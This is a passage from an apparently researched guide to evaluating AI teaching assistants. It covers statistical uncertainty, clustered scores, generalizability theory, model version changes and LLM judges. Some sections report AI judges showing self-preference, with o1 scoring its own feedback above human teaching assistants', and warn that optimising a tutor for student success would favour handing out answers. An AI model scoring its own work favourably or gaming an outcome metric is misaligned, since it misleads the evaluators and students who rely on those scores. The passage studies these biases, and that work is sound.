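Here k is the number of sessions, mᵢ is the mean without session i, and m̄ is the average of those leave-one-out means. The squared differences add up to 38.2, two thirds of that is 25.4, and the square root is about 5 points.

Three sessions give only a rough idea of how much sessions vary, so a 95% confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the mean, instead of the usual two. With a standard error of five points, the interval runs from 61% to 104%, even though no assistant can score above 100%. Ten sessions with the same spread would narrow the interval to about six points either side.

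The interval also assumes that the evaluator wants to generalise beyond these three sessions. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. An instructor who will repeat the same three sessions next year needs the fixed-set accuracy, and differences between sessions then add no uncertainty. An instructor who wants to use the tutor for other topics needs the wider accuracy. Two assistants can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider one.

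A low session mean could also have several causes. In Wlodarski's course, each topic came up in only one session, with its own prompts. If the third session had scored 73%, it would have been unclear whether the topic was hard, the prompts were badly worded, or the model had changed. An instructor could separate some of these causes by repeating one prompt in every session, or by having half the class take the topics in a different order.

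### Sixty answers, six prompts

The ten answers to each of Wlodarski's prompts are close to being ten runs of one question. If the tutor handles that question badly, most of the ten answers will score badly together. Statisticians call such data clustered, and they measure the loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of answers per prompt, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that lies between prompts. If ρ is 0, answers to the same prompt are no more alike than answers to different prompts. If ρ is 1, all answers to the same prompt get the same score, so nine of the ten are redundant.

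With ten answers per prompt and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7. Sixty answers then carry as much information as about 16 independent ones, and the true standard error is nearly twice what the usual formula gives.

Scoring more answers to the same prompts would hardly help. If Wlodarski had scored all 174 answers, 29 per prompt, the design effect would have risen to 9.4, and the full set would have carried as much information as about 18.5 independent answers. The extra 114 answers would have added the equivalent of only two or three independent ones. Scoring one answer to each of 60 unrelated prompts would provide as much information as 60 independent answers.

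The correlation can differ greatly between criteria. For the hypothetical supportiveness scores above, it would be about 0.78, because nearly all the variation comes from one prompt. At that correlation, the 60 answers would provide only as much information as seven or eight independent answers.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared ordinary and clustered standard errors on three tests of language models. One test consists of school mathematics questions translated into ten languages, so each question forms a cluster of ten. The clustered standard error on this test was 1.62 percentage points and the ordinary one was 0.86. Their ratio of 1.88 implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.28, close to the 0.3 assumed here. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

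Miller's formula works directly from the scores, without a separate estimate of ρ:

clustered standard error = √[ SE² + (1 ÷ n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ]

SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of answers, and s̄ is their mean. The sum runs over every ordered pair of different answers in the same cluster. A pair increases the error when both answers are above the mean or both are below it. Six clusters are too few for the formula to be reliable.

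### Resampling whole prompts

The bootstrap is another way to allow for clustering. A computer draws six times at random from the six prompts, putting each one back before the next draw, so the first prompt might appear twice and the last not at all. It takes all ten answers to each prompt drawn, calculates their overall mean, and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of these means gives an interval.

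With the hypothetical supportiveness scores, a third of the draws leave out the last prompt and have a mean of 33%. The interval runs from about 33% to 47%. Resampling the 60 answers individually would give an interval of about 35% to 41%, which is too narrow because it treats the eight encouraging answers as independent evidence about the tutor.

The unit to resample depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Resampling whole prompts shows how much the result might change with other questions. In a course where students write their own questions, an evaluator would resample whole students, keeping everything each student asked. Wlodarski's students all used the same wording, so resampling them would mostly measure how much the tutor's answers vary from run to run.

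Multilevel models go further by estimating several sources of variation at once:

score = overall mean + session effect + prompt effect + student effect + remainder

The model estimates how widely each kind of effect varies, and it can cope with some students asking one question and others asking thirty.

*It's Complicated* (Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues, 2026) fitted models of this kind to data from a web development course with AI-generated feedback. It analysed what students did after a first wrong submission and did not score the feedback itself. Whether the next submission was correct varied more between exercises (standard deviation 1.033 in log-odds) than between students (0.473). If the average chance of success is 50%, it falls to 26% on an exercise one standard deviation harder than average, and to 38% for a student one standard deviation weaker than average. Whether students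 ever solved the exercise varied much more between students than between exercises, so an evaluator can't assume that the same source of variation is largest for every measure.

### Where more data would help

Generalizability theory uses estimates like these to plan the next evaluation. It divides the variance of the scores among their sources, such as sessions, prompts, answers and raters, and then works out how the error would shrink with more of each. If raters score everything and each session has its own prompts, the error variance of an assistant's overall mean is approximately:

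σ²(session) ÷ S + σ²(prompt) ÷ SP + σ²(answer) ÷ SPA + σ²(rater) ÷ R + σ²(remainder) ÷ SPAR

S is the number of sessions, P the number of prompts per session, A the number of answers per prompt, and R the number of raters. The rater term covers differences in how strictly raters score. The full version adds terms for combinations, such as a rater who is unusually strict about one topic.

Suppose a pilot study finds variances of 30 for sessions, 90 for prompts, 180 for answers, 16 for raters and 100 for the remainder, all in squared percentage points. An evaluator could then compare these designs:

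| Design | Scores needed per criterion | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 sessions, 2 prompts each, 10 answers per prompt, 1 rater | 60 | 6.8 points |
| The same with 29 answers per prompt | 174 | 6.5 points |
| The first design with 2 raters | 120 | 6.1 points |
| 3 sessions, 20 prompts each, 1 answer per prompt, 1 rater | 60 | 5.7 points |
| 6 sessions, 10 prompts each, 1 answer per prompt, 1 rater | 60 | 5.2 points |
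| 6 sessions, 10 prompts each, 1 answer per prompt, 2 raters | 120 | 4.3 points |

Nearly tripling the number of answers gains 0.3 points, while spreading the original 60 over more prompts and sessions gains 1.6 points without any extra scoring. Once the answers are spread out this way, the single rater is the largest source of error.

Comparisons between assistants need a different calculation. If two assistants answer the same prompts and the same raters score them, a hard prompt or a strict rater affects both, and only differences that can change their order count as error. The generalizability coefficient expresses how dependable such a ranking is:

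G = σ²(what is being ranked) ÷ [σ²(what is being ranked) + error variance that can change the order]

In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) uses simulated scores for 120 emails by learners of English. Three language models score each email five times with each of four wordings of the same instructions. Repeated runs with the same model and wording agree almost perfectly, with a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93. But the variance between emails is 1.089 and the error variance of a single score is 0.386, so G is only 1.089 ÷ (1.089 + 0.386), or 0.74.

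Five runs with the same wording and model raise G to 0.78, while four runs spread over two wordings and two models raise it to 0.88. The repeated runs agreed so well because each reflected the same model's biases.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to real data from tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of complete systems, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models regardless of the software around them. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised a model ranking's reliability by at most 0.097, because each test had tried only two or three kinds of surrounding software. A course assistant's score likewise applies to the whole system, including its guardrail and reference material, and is weaker evidence about how the same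 model would behave in another assistant.

Cost can still be a reason to stop improving the design. In Messing's safety study, using three judges and three wordings of the instructions instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A full design with five wordings, three judges and eight repetitions cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

Variance estimates from a small pilot are uncertain. In Kishore's example, the estimated variance between the three models' average scores is 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. An estimate based on three sessions would be about as imprecise, so generalizability theory can't make up for having so few sessions.

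### The same prompt again

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a second run can produce a different answer. In *Feedback-Generation for Programming Exercises With GPT-4*, Azaiz, Kiesler and Strickroth (2024) sent 55 student programs to GPT-4 Turbo three times each with the same prompt and settings, then categorized all 165 replies.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
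| Fully correct and complete, loop exercise (33 programs) | 21 | 19 | 18 |
| Fully correct and complete, queue exercise (22 programs) | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Suggests an optimisation, loop exercise | 19 | 10 | 5 |
| Suggests an optimisation, queue exercise | 19 | 21 | 22 |

Across both exercises, 58% of the replies were fully correct in the first run and 49% in each of the others. An evaluator who had stopped after the first run could have overestimated the next run's rate by nine percentage points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall from 19 optimisation tips to five. The coders may have applied the category differently, or OpenAI's service may have changed, though that is a guess.

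The total also doesn't show whether the same programs got bad replies each time. In an example from NIST, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks. On one task, about small tables of data, the models were fairly consistent on any given question but did much better on some questions than others. On the other, about logical arguments, their answers to the same question varied more. A teacher could warn students about a question that an assistant always gets wrong, but not about an error that turns up in one run out of six.

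Miller calculates how much repeated runs reduce the variance of the average score when answers are either right or wrong and the questions range evenly from impossible to certain. With K runs per question, the variance is (1 + 2 ÷ K) ÷ 3 of its value with one run. Two runs remove a third of the variance and four remove half, but no number of runs can remove more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

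Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters its choice of words, to make results more consistent, unless students will use the assistant at that setting. At a lower temperature, a model that was right 60% of the time on a question may become right every time, which hides its uncertainty without removing it. Even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical results. Messing cites an experiment in which the computing infrastructure caused accuracy to vary between runs, with standard deviations of up to nine percentage points.

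When a language model does the scoring, its scores vary too. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) had a model grade each response ten times. For 83% of responses, the highest and lowest grades were less than 1.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. The study used the average of the ten grades, which reduces random variation but not a consistent preference for, say, long answers.

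The quality of human help also varies. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, 79% of the model's messages scored at least 8 out of 10, compared with 62% of the human teaching assistants' messages.

### When the model changes

Wlodarski froze the prompts before the first session, but an instructor can't freeze the model behind a commercial service, and the company may update that model without notice. His sessions took place within about a week and a half, which limits the risk, but an update is much more likely to affect a comparison between one semester and the next.

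Results can differ far more between model versions than between runs of the same version. Azaiz and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on programs from a dataset that earlier research had used to test GPT-3.5. The share of fully correct and complete replies rose from 31% with GPT-3.5 to 52% with GPT-4 Turbo, but the median reply became four times as long. Changing the model can therefore raise the accuracy score and lower the cognitive load score.

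An overall score may change little even when the score on one criterion changes a lot. *Evaluating and Improving Pedagogical Fit in LLM-Based AI Tutors* (2026) compares four models on 30 answers each. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini got similar overall scores, 0.638 and 0.557 out of 1, but their scores for scaffolding were 0.492 and 0.087. A course that switched from ChatGPT to Gemini would lose most of the scaffolding, with only a modest drop in the overall score.

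Mihaylova and colleagues used a different OpenAI model in each of three periods: o3-mini in autumn 2025, GPT-5-mini in spring 2026 and GPT-5.5 in June. In autumn, students who received a hint about a single issue resubmitted faster than students without AI feedback. In spring they resubmitted more slowly, and in June they were faster again. An average over the three periods would have hidden both reversals. But the students, the prompts and the rules for receiving feedback also changed during the study, so the researchers don't attribute the differences to the models.

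Kishore recommends recording the exact model version and the date of access, keeping the raw output, and using downloadable models where possible, since nobody else can change those. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026), for example, names the dated version of GPT-4.1 used to label the tutors' feedback. An instructor could also send the assistant the same ten test questions before every session and have raters score all the answers together at the end, without knowing their dates. A sudden shift in those answers would suggest a change in the model rather than in the students or the topic.

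### Follow-up questions

Wlodarski left out students' follow-up questions, which was reasonable for a first evaluation. But in follow-ups, students say they still don't understand or ask for the whole solution, and an assistant that does well on prepared prompts may do worse there.

In *MMTutorBench* (2025), a test of mathematics tutoring, GPT-5's score for understanding the problem rose slightly between the second and third turns of a conversation, from 0.87 to 0.91. Another of its scores fell from 0.18 to 0.09 as the model became more likely to give the answer away.

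In a much larger comparison, Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, analysed 9,490 conversations from benchmarks and real use. A language model rated how much scaffolding the tutor gave, from 1 to 5, and how far the student took it up, on a scale from −1 (the student sets the direction) to 1 (the student follows the tutor). Four of their nine datasets show the contrast, with standard deviations after the means:

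| Conversations | Scaffolding | Student uptake |
|---|---|---|
| MathDial: human tutors and simulated students | 3.70 ± 0.82 | 0.75 ± 0.18 |
| CoMTA: selected chats with a Socratic tutor | 4.05 ± 0.42 | 0.68 ± 0.28 |
| StemChat: university students and a guiding chatbot | 2.86 ± 1.01 | 0.30 ± 0.41 |
| StudyChat: coding coursework and an ordinary chatbot | 1.67 ± 0.70 | −0.02 ± 0.40 |

StemChat was instructed to guide students, but its scaffolding varied more between conversations than in any of the other datasets. In one conversation, it guided the student until the student explicitly demanded the answer, and then gave it. Prescribed prompts would not have produced that exchange. Low uptake isn't always bad, since a student may have a good reason to change the subject. The uptake ratings are also only moderately reliable. Two people who checked 282 conversations agreed with 78.9% of the ratings.

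To include follow-ups, an evaluator can draw whole conversations at random and score every answer, noting its position in the conversation. But if one student asks 40 questions and nine others ask four each, that student accounts for more than half of the answers. Neagu and colleagues averaged the scores within each conversation first, so that every conversation counted equally. That suits a teacher who wants to know how good a typical conversation is, whereas averaging over all the answers describes a typical answer. The two averages can differ considerably if students ask the most questions when the assistant isn't helping.

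## Automatic scoring: text measures and LLM judges

Testing more prompts, sessions and whole conversations means scoring more answers, and expert scores are expensive. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) estimate that checking five models' feedback on 366 faulty Python programs took 200 person-hours. By contrast, Van Mullem and colleagues paid about half a US cent for each answer Gemini 3 Flash gave to students' questions, and a model that scores answers handles a similar amount of text. Evaluators can replace human raters with text measures, which a program computes from the words of an answer, or with an LLM judge, a language model that applies the rubric.

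### What text measures capture

Shin and colleagues had two experts score 249 CodeHelp answers and also computed about two dozen text measures for each answer. They compared the measures with the expert scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores put the answers in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Measure | What it captures | Correlation with expert scores |
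|---|---|---|
| Characters, words or sentences | How much the student has to read | −0.27 to −0.30 for relevant guidance; −0.20 to −0.23 for overall quality |
| Length of answer ÷ length of question | Whether the answer is out of proportion | −0.23 for identifying the mistake; −0.22 for locating it |
| Share of distinct word pairs and triples | Variety of wording | −0.16 to −0.17 for overall quality |
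| Words shared by question and answer | Whether the answer uses the student's own terms | 0.21 for identifying; 0.18 for locating |
| Word-by-word similarity of meaning | Whether the answer is on the same subject, even in other words | 0.24 for relevant guidance; 0.23 for overall quality |
| Similarity inside a language model's layers | How alike the model's internal representations of question and answer are | 0.28 to 0.30 for identifying; 0.24 to 0.27 for locating |

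Most of the correlations were no stronger than 0.30, so each accounted for at most about 9% of the variation in ranks. The directions of the correlations are plausible. Answers that stayed close to the student's question tended to contain better diagnoses, and the guidance in longer answers tended to be less relevant.

For accuracy of guidance, nearly all the correlations were close to zero. The experts passed almost 90% of answers on this criterion, so no measure could have correlated with it much above 0.5, but that limit doesn't explain correlations near zero. Correct and incorrect guidance can look alike. In the has_repeats exercise, "Start the inner loop at i + 1" and "Start the inner loop at i - 1" have the same length and almost the same words, but only the first repairs the program.

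Turning the finding on length into a rule would also be risky. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, authors who wrote longer messages tended to score higher (correlation 0.50), but with only ten authors this could be chance. Many of the messages were about 20 words long, so the shortest ones probably left out something the student needed.

Older measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. Maurya and colleagues object that there can be many good replies to a student's mistake, and that a bare "Hello" can inflate such scores. Simple measures still suit simple criteria, and Van Mullem and colleagues recommend counting the words if answers must stay under 100 words.

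### Building an LLM judge

Van Mullem and colleagues describe their judge in enough detail to follow it step by step:

1. An expert writes a reference answer to each student question.
2. The researchers write a prompt containing the reference answer, the answer to be scored and a rubric from 0 to 5. The judge has to list the core points of the reference answer, the points that are missing and the points that are extra, then justify a score.
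3. An expert scores 100 answers with the same rubric. Half come from a prompt that tended to produce long-winded answers, and half from one that asked for brevity and sometimes lost essential details.
4. The researchers compare the judge's scores with the expert's, read its justifications, reword the prompt and repeat until agreement stops improving.
5. The judge scores the answers of every model in the comparison.

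The judge matched the expert's score on 55% of the 100 answers and came within one point on 92%, with a linear weighted kappa of 0.66. These figures probably overstate the agreement a little, because the researchers had tuned the prompt on the same 100 answers. An evaluator can avoid this by setting aside some expert-scored answers until the prompt is final.

Gaps in the reference answer also affect the judge's scores. One model correctly told the student with the distance program to store the converted angles, and added that the program should round the final distance instead of truncating it. The judge and the expert both gave this answer 4 out of 5 because of the extra remark. But the remark identified a second real mistake, since the exercise asks for a rounded distance and the student's program truncates it. The reference answer didn't mention this mistake, and the judge's prompt contained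 neither the exercise nor the student's code.

Reference answers can bring LLM judges' scores closer to human ones. In their comparison of eight models, Koutcheme and colleagues had judges score 456 replies with and without the correct diagnosis and fix for the student's program. Without this reference, the judge first diagnosed the program itself. Adding the reference raised kappa with the human scores from 0.34 to 0.60 for GPT-4o and from 0.36 to 0.65 for Llama-3.1-70B. A judge that can't find the bug can't detect that a reply missed it, and without the reference most judges answered "yes" to most criteria.

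### Agreement with human raters

| Study | Judge and task | Kappa, judge and humans | Kappa between humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koutcheme and colleagues, 150 replies | GPT-4: finds all the mistakes | 0.48 | One expert |
| | GPT-4: finds at least one | 0.22 | One expert |
| | GPT-4: invents none | 0.40 | One expert |
| Koutcheme and colleagues, 456 replies | GPT-4o with a reference: six criteria | 0.60 | 0.54, on a trial set |
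| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini: level of help | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Van Mullem and colleagues | Custom judge: teaching points covered | 0.66, weighted | Not reported |

The 150 replies are the GPT-3.5 answers from the Finnish Dart course. GPT-4's grading was too lenient. It passed 95% of the replies the expert considered complete, but also about half of those the expert considered incomplete. Koutcheme and colleagues therefore advised against using GPT-4 to check individual replies before students see them. They thought it was more useful for comparing prompts or models over many replies, alongside human scores.

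Lee and colleagues' classifier often mistook solutions for explanations. People agreed closely on that distinction, so the low kappa reflects the classifier's errors more than a flaw in the scale. The classifier also missed both hints in the sample, which makes it a poor choice for evaluating an assistant whose guardrail is supposed to produce hints.

*Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (2025) describes a public competition in automatic scoring for mathematics tutoring. Teams built systems to predict human labels for four of Maurya and colleagues' dimensions: identifying the mistake, locating it, giving guidance and making the next step clear. In *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026) report best macro F1 scores of about 0.58 to 0.72. F1 combines the share of answers with a given label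 that a system finds and how often it is right when it uses that label. Macro F1 averages this over the three labels, so a system can't score well by ignoring the rare ones. Agreement between the human annotators was a kappa of about 0.65, which isn't directly comparable with F1. Prometheus 2, a model built specifically for judging, did worse when Maurya and colleagues tried it, with scores that correlated poorly, and often negatively, with the human labels.

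More recent tests are more encouraging, though none of them concerns programming help:

- In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), a model's scores for replies in mathematics had a rank correlation of 0.71 with those of experienced tutors. It was 0.79 for how caring a reply was, but only 0.54 for how useful it was.
- *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026) tested whether Gemini 3 Flash could replace a human in classifying feedback. The test leaves out each of three annotators in turn and checks whether the model agrees with the others better than that person does. With ten examples in its prompt, Gemini beat two of the three, and with three or seven examples it beat only one.
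- *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (2026) reports at least 80% accuracy on every criterion for a judge of Socratic dialogues. If 80% of the dialogues pass a criterion, a judge that always says "pass" does as well.
- *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for software specifications, breaks quality down into explicit criteria that a response either satisfies or doesn't. A single model judgement agreed with a human reviewer about as well as two reviewers agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.74 and 0.75.

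The last result suggests that LLM judges do better on narrow criteria than on broad ones such as usefulness. It is still unclear how well the strongest models of late 2026 would judge a debugging hint.

Comparing an LLM judge with human agreement can also mislead. Suppose three people rate an answer "yes" or "no" and split two to one. Only one of the three pairs agrees, so pairwise agreement is 33%, but a coin toss matches the majority 50% of the time. A judge that guesses at random can therefore look better than people on disputed answers. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) avoids this by comparing one held-out person with the rest of the panel and using the result as the judge's baseline. It does this separately for answers with more and less consensus.

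### One model and nine teaching assistants

The code-reading study, *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, compares human and model scores on the same messages. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, wrote one message for each of 90 student answers. Nine teaching assistants wrote 30 messages each, so every answer also had three human messages. The teaching assistants had no special training and no time limit. They and o1 received nearly the same guidelines, which covered all five rubric criteria.

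The three researchers' scores averaged 8.50 out of 10 for o1 and 7.91 for the teaching assistants. Only two of the nine assistants averaged higher than o1. The best, also a co-instructor of the course, averaged 9.63. The weakest averaged 5.97 and typically wrote "Incorrect answer" followed by the solution, but even that person sometimes wrote a better message than o1. The number of semesters an assistant had taught made practically no difference to their score.

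The researchers then had o1 score all 360 messages with the full rubric. These are the average weighted kappas for each criterion:

| Criterion | Two researchers | A researcher and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges what is right | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Identifies the issue | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Gives guidance | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Conceals the answer | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Uses conversational language | 0.32 | 0.28 |
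| Total score | 0.56 | 0.34 |

The paper's text describes the kappas with o1 as generally about 0.1 lower, but the average gap is between 0.15 and 0.24 on four of the five criteria. This may be partly because the researchers had calibrated together, while o1 had only the written rubric.

As a judge, o1 also gave its own messages higher total scores than the researchers did, and gave the teaching assistants' messages lower ones. Both differences were statistically significant, but the paper shows their size only in charts. The researchers' scores put o1 0.59 points ahead of the average teaching assistant, and o1's own scores put it further ahead. It scored itself too high on acknowledgement, identification and concealment, and scored the teaching assistants too low on acknowledgement and guidance.

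Besides favoring its own messages, o1 rated the teaching assistants differently from the researchers. The researchers gave one assistant an average of 9.63 and another 7.03, but o1 rated the two about equally. It also rated the second above a third, whom the researchers had given 8.67. These ratings are based on how often each person's message beat o1's, so o1's bias toward its own messages may have narrowed the differences between assistants, but it is a less convincing explanation for the reversed order.

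Earlier research suggests that models give higher scores to text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. A judge from another company may therefore share some of this preference if its training data were similar.

### What a biased judge does to a comparison

For a yes-or-no criterion, the share of answers that a judge passes is:

share passed = g × t + (1 − g) × f

Here g is the true share of good answers, t is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and f is the share of bad answers that it passes. Jain and colleagues tested 14 models as judges of feedback on student programs. Most passed more than 96% of the valid feedback, but they typically also passed more than 75% of the invalid feedback.

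If a judge passes 96% of good answers (t) and 75% of bad ones (f), an assistant with 95% good answers scores 95.0%, and one with 80% scores 91.8%. The judge ranks the two assistants correctly but shrinks the 15-point gap between them to about three points, which a small sample could easily miss.

Self-preference, an LLM judge's tendency to favor answers from its own model, can make two equally good assistants score differently. Suppose 80% of each assistant's answers are good, and the judge passes 96% of the good answers from both. If it passes 60% of the bad answers from one assistant but 90% of those from the other, which runs on the same model as the judge, the scores are 88.8% and 94.8%.

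Petukhova and colleagues found a case where the choice of judge reversed a ranking. They scored several mathematics tutors with GPT-5 and with LoMTL, a much smaller model trained for the purpose. These are the shares of factually correct replies that each judge considered fully actionable:

| Tutor | Judged by GPT-5 | Judged by LoMTL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for tutoring | 62% | 92% |
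| SocraticLM | 65% | 92% |

The researchers found that GPT-5's replies often revealed the whole solution, which left the student nothing to do. That could be self-preference or just a different idea of "actionable". LoMTL also had a weakness, since SocraticLM's replies were often general questions that had little to do with the student's mistake. In pairwise comparisons, people preferred the trained Qwen model's replies to GPT-5's in 54% of cases. Their rankings agreed slightly better with LoMTL's (kappa 0.52) than with GPT-5's (0.44), but the comparison covered only 35 dialogues.

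### Remedies

The simplest precaution is to choose a judge from a model family that none of the assistants belong to. Koutcheme and colleagues recommend this because their judges generally did better on other models' feedback than on their own. A different model family won't remove a shared preference for familiar text, and it is hard to find one when the comparison includes all the major companies' models.

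A panel of judges may help, depending on how it votes. Koutcheme and colleagues' panel of three small models did worse than its best member. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites another study in which a mixed panel of small judges tracked human raters better than one large judge. Jain and colleagues compared voting rules for their 14 judges, after repairing outputs in the wrong format. The panel's estimate of any assistant's share of valid feedback was off by at most 4.8 percentage points with a majority vote, and by at most 2.8 points when any four judges could veto a piece of feedback.

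The veto still caught only 31% of the invalid feedback. The overall shares were nearly right because the panel also rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback, and these errors largely cancelled out. A teacher could use such a panel to estimate how often an assistant is wrong, but not to identify reliably which answers to correct.

If human raters also score a sample, an evaluator can estimate t and f and solve the equation for the true share:

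g = (share passed − f) ÷ (t − f)

For the second assistant above, this gives (91.8 − 75) ÷ (96 − 75), or 80%, the correct figure. But dividing by 0.21 makes any error in the share passed almost five times as large. Jain and colleagues fitted a version of this equation to all 14 judges and 14 models at once. With human labels for five models, they reduced the largest error to 1.2 points.

Their method assumes that a judge's t and f are the same for every assistant, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. Self-preference violates it. In the example with two equally good assistants, using the f of 60% to correct the score of the judge's own model raises it from 94.8% to 96.7%, further from the true 80%. The human sample therefore has to include answers from every assistant in the comparison.

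A safer calculation avoids the division. For each assistant, raters check a random sample of the answers that the judge passed and another of those it failed, without seeing the verdicts. The estimate is then:

g = share passed × share of passes that raters confirm + share failed × share of failures that raters overturn

How much work this saves depends on the judge. If 80% of an assistant's answers are good, 100 human scores alone give a standard error of 4.0 percentage points. Adding the judge with t = 96% and f = 75% reduces it only to 3.8, even if the judge scores thousands of answers. A judge with t = 95% and f = 10% would reduce it to 2.3. Reaching 2.3 with human scores alone would take about 300 of them.

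## Do rubric scores predict what students do and learn?

Even a careful estimate of the share of good answers describes only the assistant. An assistant may explain the self-comparison in has_repeats accurately, in plain words and without giving away the fix, but the student may still skip the explanation, misread it, or repair the loop and make the same mistake in next week's exercise.

Studies of AI teaching assistants measure four different outcomes:

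| Outcome | Usual measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Quality according to experts | Rubric scores | Students may not read or understand a good answer |
| Students' opinion | Ratings and surveys | Students may like an answer because it saves them work, or miss its errors |
| What students do with the help | The next submission, number of attempts, time taken | Copying a solution looks like success |
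| What students can later do without it | A test or new exercise with no assistant | Lectures, friends and other chatbots also affect the result |

Many evaluations do not measure what students learn. *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (2026), for example, relies mainly on surveys from a four-week deployment and leaves learning outcomes to future work.

To test whether rubric scores predict learning, researchers need to randomly assign students to receive answers with different scores, then test them later without the assistant. Random assignment is necessary because students who struggle get more feedback and do worse in exams, whatever the feedback is like. In the web development course that Mihaylova and colleagues studied, submissions that followed longer feedback were less likely to be correct, and students who had received feedback in a part of the course were less likely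 to solve that part's final project. Long messages may confuse students, but messy programs also give a model more to write about. The researchers warn that their comparisons don't show what effect the feedback had.

Even when students are randomly assigned to assistants, comparing two assistants isn't enough to validate a rubric. If students learn more from one of them, a rubric that scored them at random would still rank that one higher half the time.

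### Two tutors at Berkeley

*The Missing Evaluation Axis*, by Rose Niousha and colleagues, makes the most direct comparison of rubric scores with students' behaviour. Its data come from a first programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. About 1,000 students take the course each semester. Whenever a program failed a test, the student received the test results and a message from an AI tutor, and could resubmit as often as they liked. The data cover 10,235 submissions to ten problems that appeared in both autumn 2024 and autumn 2025.

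Both tutors ran on GPT-4. The 2024 tutor received the problem, the student's current and earlier code, and the test results. The 2025 tutor also had an instructor-written list of common misconceptions. It picked the ones that seemed to fit, then wrote feedback about them.

Niousha and colleagues scored the messages with the eight dimensions that Maurya and colleagues had developed for mathematics tutoring, though they accepted a neutral tone as well as an encouraging one. They then looked at what the student changed in the next submission. For each sentence of feedback, a language model judged whether it had influenced the edit and, if so, whether the student had applied it correctly. This gives two scores per message:

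use = sentences that influenced the edit ÷ sentences in the message

success = sentences applied correctly ÷ sentences that influenced the edit

Suppose a tutor sends four sentences about has_repeats, and two of them lead the student to change where the inner loop starts, so use is 50%. If the student starts the loop at 1 instead of i + 1, the edit follows the advice but doesn't fix the program, so success is 0%.

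| | 2024 tutor | 2025 tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the mistake | 94.2% | 98.2% |
| Locates the mistake | 90.0% | 95.8% |
| Doesn't reveal the answer | 94.0% | 99.7% |
| Gives guidance | 89.0% | 89.9% |
| Makes the next step clear | 89.2% | 88.0% |
| Use, lowest and highest of five assignments | 64% to 74% | 81% to 86% |
| Success, lowest and highest of five assignments | 26% to 60% | 52% to 56% |

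On every assignment, the share of feedback that students used was 9 to 21 percentage points higher with the 2025 tutor. The success rate rose from 26% to 56% on the first assignment and from 33% to 52% on the second. It rose by about three points on the third and five on the fifth, though neither rise was statistically significant, and fell by about five points on the fourth.

The rubric did separate the tutors, though usually by less than the figures for use did. The raw rubric scores look much closer together than those figures, but a few points near the top of a scale can be a big change. The share of messages that revealed the answer fell from 6% to 0.35%, a seventeenfold drop. In standardised units, which allow for this, the tutors differed by 0.38 on not revealing the answer and by roughly 0.3 to 0.7 on use, depending on the assignment.

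Within each semester, students used a larger share of the messages that met the rubric's criteria than of those that didn't. Most criteria had little relation to whether students applied the advice correctly. The exception was revealing the answer. Students applied the advice correctly more often when the message revealed the answer than when it didn't (68% against 51% for the 2024 tutor, and 79% against 53% for the 2025 tutor). The 2025 comparison rests on at most about 25 revealing messages, but the pattern is expected, because a student who copies a correct answer has applied it correctly. Tuning a tutor to raise this success rate would therefore produce one that hands out solutions.

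### How far the Berkeley figures can be trusted

Each tutor was used in a different semester, so the 2025 students may have used more of the feedback because they were different students, or because another year of using chatbots had made them more likely to act on a model's feedback. Niousha and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to assign tutors at random within one semester.

Nobody observed whether students read the messages, so the measure of use may credit feedback that had no effect. If a student found the bug from the failed tests and made the same edit the tutor suggested, the judge would probably count the feedback as used. A tutor that diagnoses more bugs correctly will get more of this undeserved credit. Shorter messages can also score higher, because a student who acts on one sentence has used 100% of a one-sentence message but perhaps only 20% of a five-sentence one.

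GPT-4.1 assigned all the labels for the rubric, use and success. Two people checked only 20 interactions, a very small sample. Their agreement with the model (kappa) was 0.67 to 0.76 for use and 0.80 to 1.00 for success, but only 0.44 and 0.65 for the rubric. Noisier rubric labels would weaken any relationship between the rubric and what students did.

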